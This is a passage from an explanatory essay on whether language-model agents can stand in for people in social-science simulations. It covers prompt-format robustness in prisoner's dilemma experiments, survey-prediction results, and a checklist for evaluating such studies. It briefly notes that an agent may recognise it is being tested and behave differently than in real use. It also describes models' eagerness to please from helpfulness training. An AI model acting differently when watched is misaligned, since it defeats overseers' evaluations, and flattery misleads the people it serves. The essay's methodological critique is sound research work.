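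The audit's recognition figures come from models released in 2026, but the reruns for which the auditors name a model used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, so the audit doesn't show that the newer models' better recognition changes their behaviour. Researchers could test this by disguising a familiar game without changing its payoffs. Curvo and colleagues' shared house disguised the lake game in this way, but the models may have done better there for reasons other than failing to recognise the game.

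The auditors suggest using models trained only on old texts, which contain nothing about later experiments. This would prevent a model from repeating a known result, but the stand-ins would reflect the attitudes of an earlier century. The examples the auditors name are also fairly small models.

The auditors explicitly exclude claims about AI agents themselves, so their criticism doesn't apply to studies of agents, such as Magentic Marketplace. An agent in such a study might still recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use, but the right comparison would then be with the same agent in real use rather than with people.

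### A paragraph or a list

A simulation can pass all six criteria and still depend on a trivial choice. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers described each agent as a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but varied the format of this description.

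GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when they used a bulleted list instead of a plain paragraph. In the same test of formats, cooperation shifted by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format doesn't matter.

Most choices mattered much less. Changing how agents saw the history of the game usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted on a social network. Showing them ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%, and changing how much they remembered had no significant effect. Shifts of 76 or 77 points were therefore unusual, but they came from a choice that many researchers wouldn't think to report.

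Some changes in the result are informative. When the researchers began with a network slightly more sorted by opinion, the like-minded share of contact rose from 46.2% to 54.2%, making most contact like-minded. Real networks also differ in how sorted they are, so the finding helps show where an echo chamber might form. A change caused by using a list instead of a paragraph is a fault, because that difference has no counterpart in society.

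Ye and colleagues want the amount of testing to depend on the claim. A study that only explores a possibility needs some evidence that the result isn't due to one prompt or one model, one that claims to explain a mechanism needs more, and one that recommends a policy needs the most. They expect some to object that such tests require too many resources, and answer that researchers can test the choices most likely to affect their claim and report which others they left untested. That seems reasonable, but stable results can still be wrong. For example, DeepSeek's agents barely responded to the change of format, which doesn't show whether they cooperate as often as people do.

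### What the defenders can point to

The strongest evidence that language models can stand in for people comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different messages to different people and compare their answers. Hewitt and colleagues studied 70 such experiments with representative American samples. According to Anthis and colleagues, who cite the study, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects after an adjustment for measurement error. The adjustment is legitimate because the measured effects are noisy, so even a perfect forecaster wouldn't match them exactly. Anthis and colleagues also cite Binz and colleagues, who further trained a language model on data from 160 psychology experiments and found that it predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models.

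These impressive results show that language models know something useful about how people respond. A campaign with fifty possible messages could reasonably use a model to choose the five worth testing on people. But the 91% measures how well the predictions follow the differences between experiments. It would be just as high if every prediction were three times too large, and Park and colleagues' agents did exaggerate effects. Participants in a survey experiment also respond separately, so success there doesn't show that a model can predict what happens when people influence each other.

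Anthis and colleagues recommend using language models as stand-ins for people in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false alarm. They discuss five problems with these stand-ins: too little variety, bias against particular groups, eagerness to please, reaching humanlike answers in ways people don't, and failure in unfamiliar situations. The eagerness to please comes partly from training models to be helpful assistants. In one study they cite, GPT-4 trusted the other player in a game more than people did, and unlike people, it obeyed a simple instruction to trust that player. One remedy they suggest is to ask the model to predict, as an expert would, how a person will respond, instead of asking it to play that person.

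They expect progress in AI to help, but better models may not be enough. Park and colleagues' interview agents matched 68.85% of answers in the first version of the study and 69.4% in the revised version with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. The revised test excludes questions that overlap with the interview, which probably makes it harder. Within the revised study, better information about each person made a much larger difference.

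Failure in unfamiliar situations is the hardest of these problems for researchers studying how AI will change a market or a social network. They most want stand-ins where there are no human data yet, but without those data they can't check whether the stand-ins behave like people. Koster and colleagues partly got around this, but they had to record people's choices in the same game first.

### What to look for in a study

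Someone reading a study that uses language models in place of people should look for the following:

- A clear statement of whether the conclusion is about people or about AI agents, and whether it describes a possibility, an explanation or a forecast.
- A comparison with people on the same outcome, preferably with data that the model can't have seen in training. The comparison should cover the variation between people as well as the average, and include a simple baseline such as always choosing the commonest answer.
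- The complete prompts, with a test of what happens when the researchers remove any sentence that describes the expected result.
- A version in which the agents don't interact. If agents on their own produce the same pattern, their influence on each other didn't cause it.
- Repeated runs with reworded and reformatted instructions and with models from several companies. Agents in the same run affect each other, so five runs with a thousand agents each provide five independent results, not five thousand.

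An exploratory study can be useful without all of these, as long as the researchers say what they left out. A government or company that plans to change its rules because of the result should also ask for a trial with people. Before the trial begins, the researchers should write down the simulation's prediction, including the size of the effect, so that they can't adjust the model afterwards to fit what people did.
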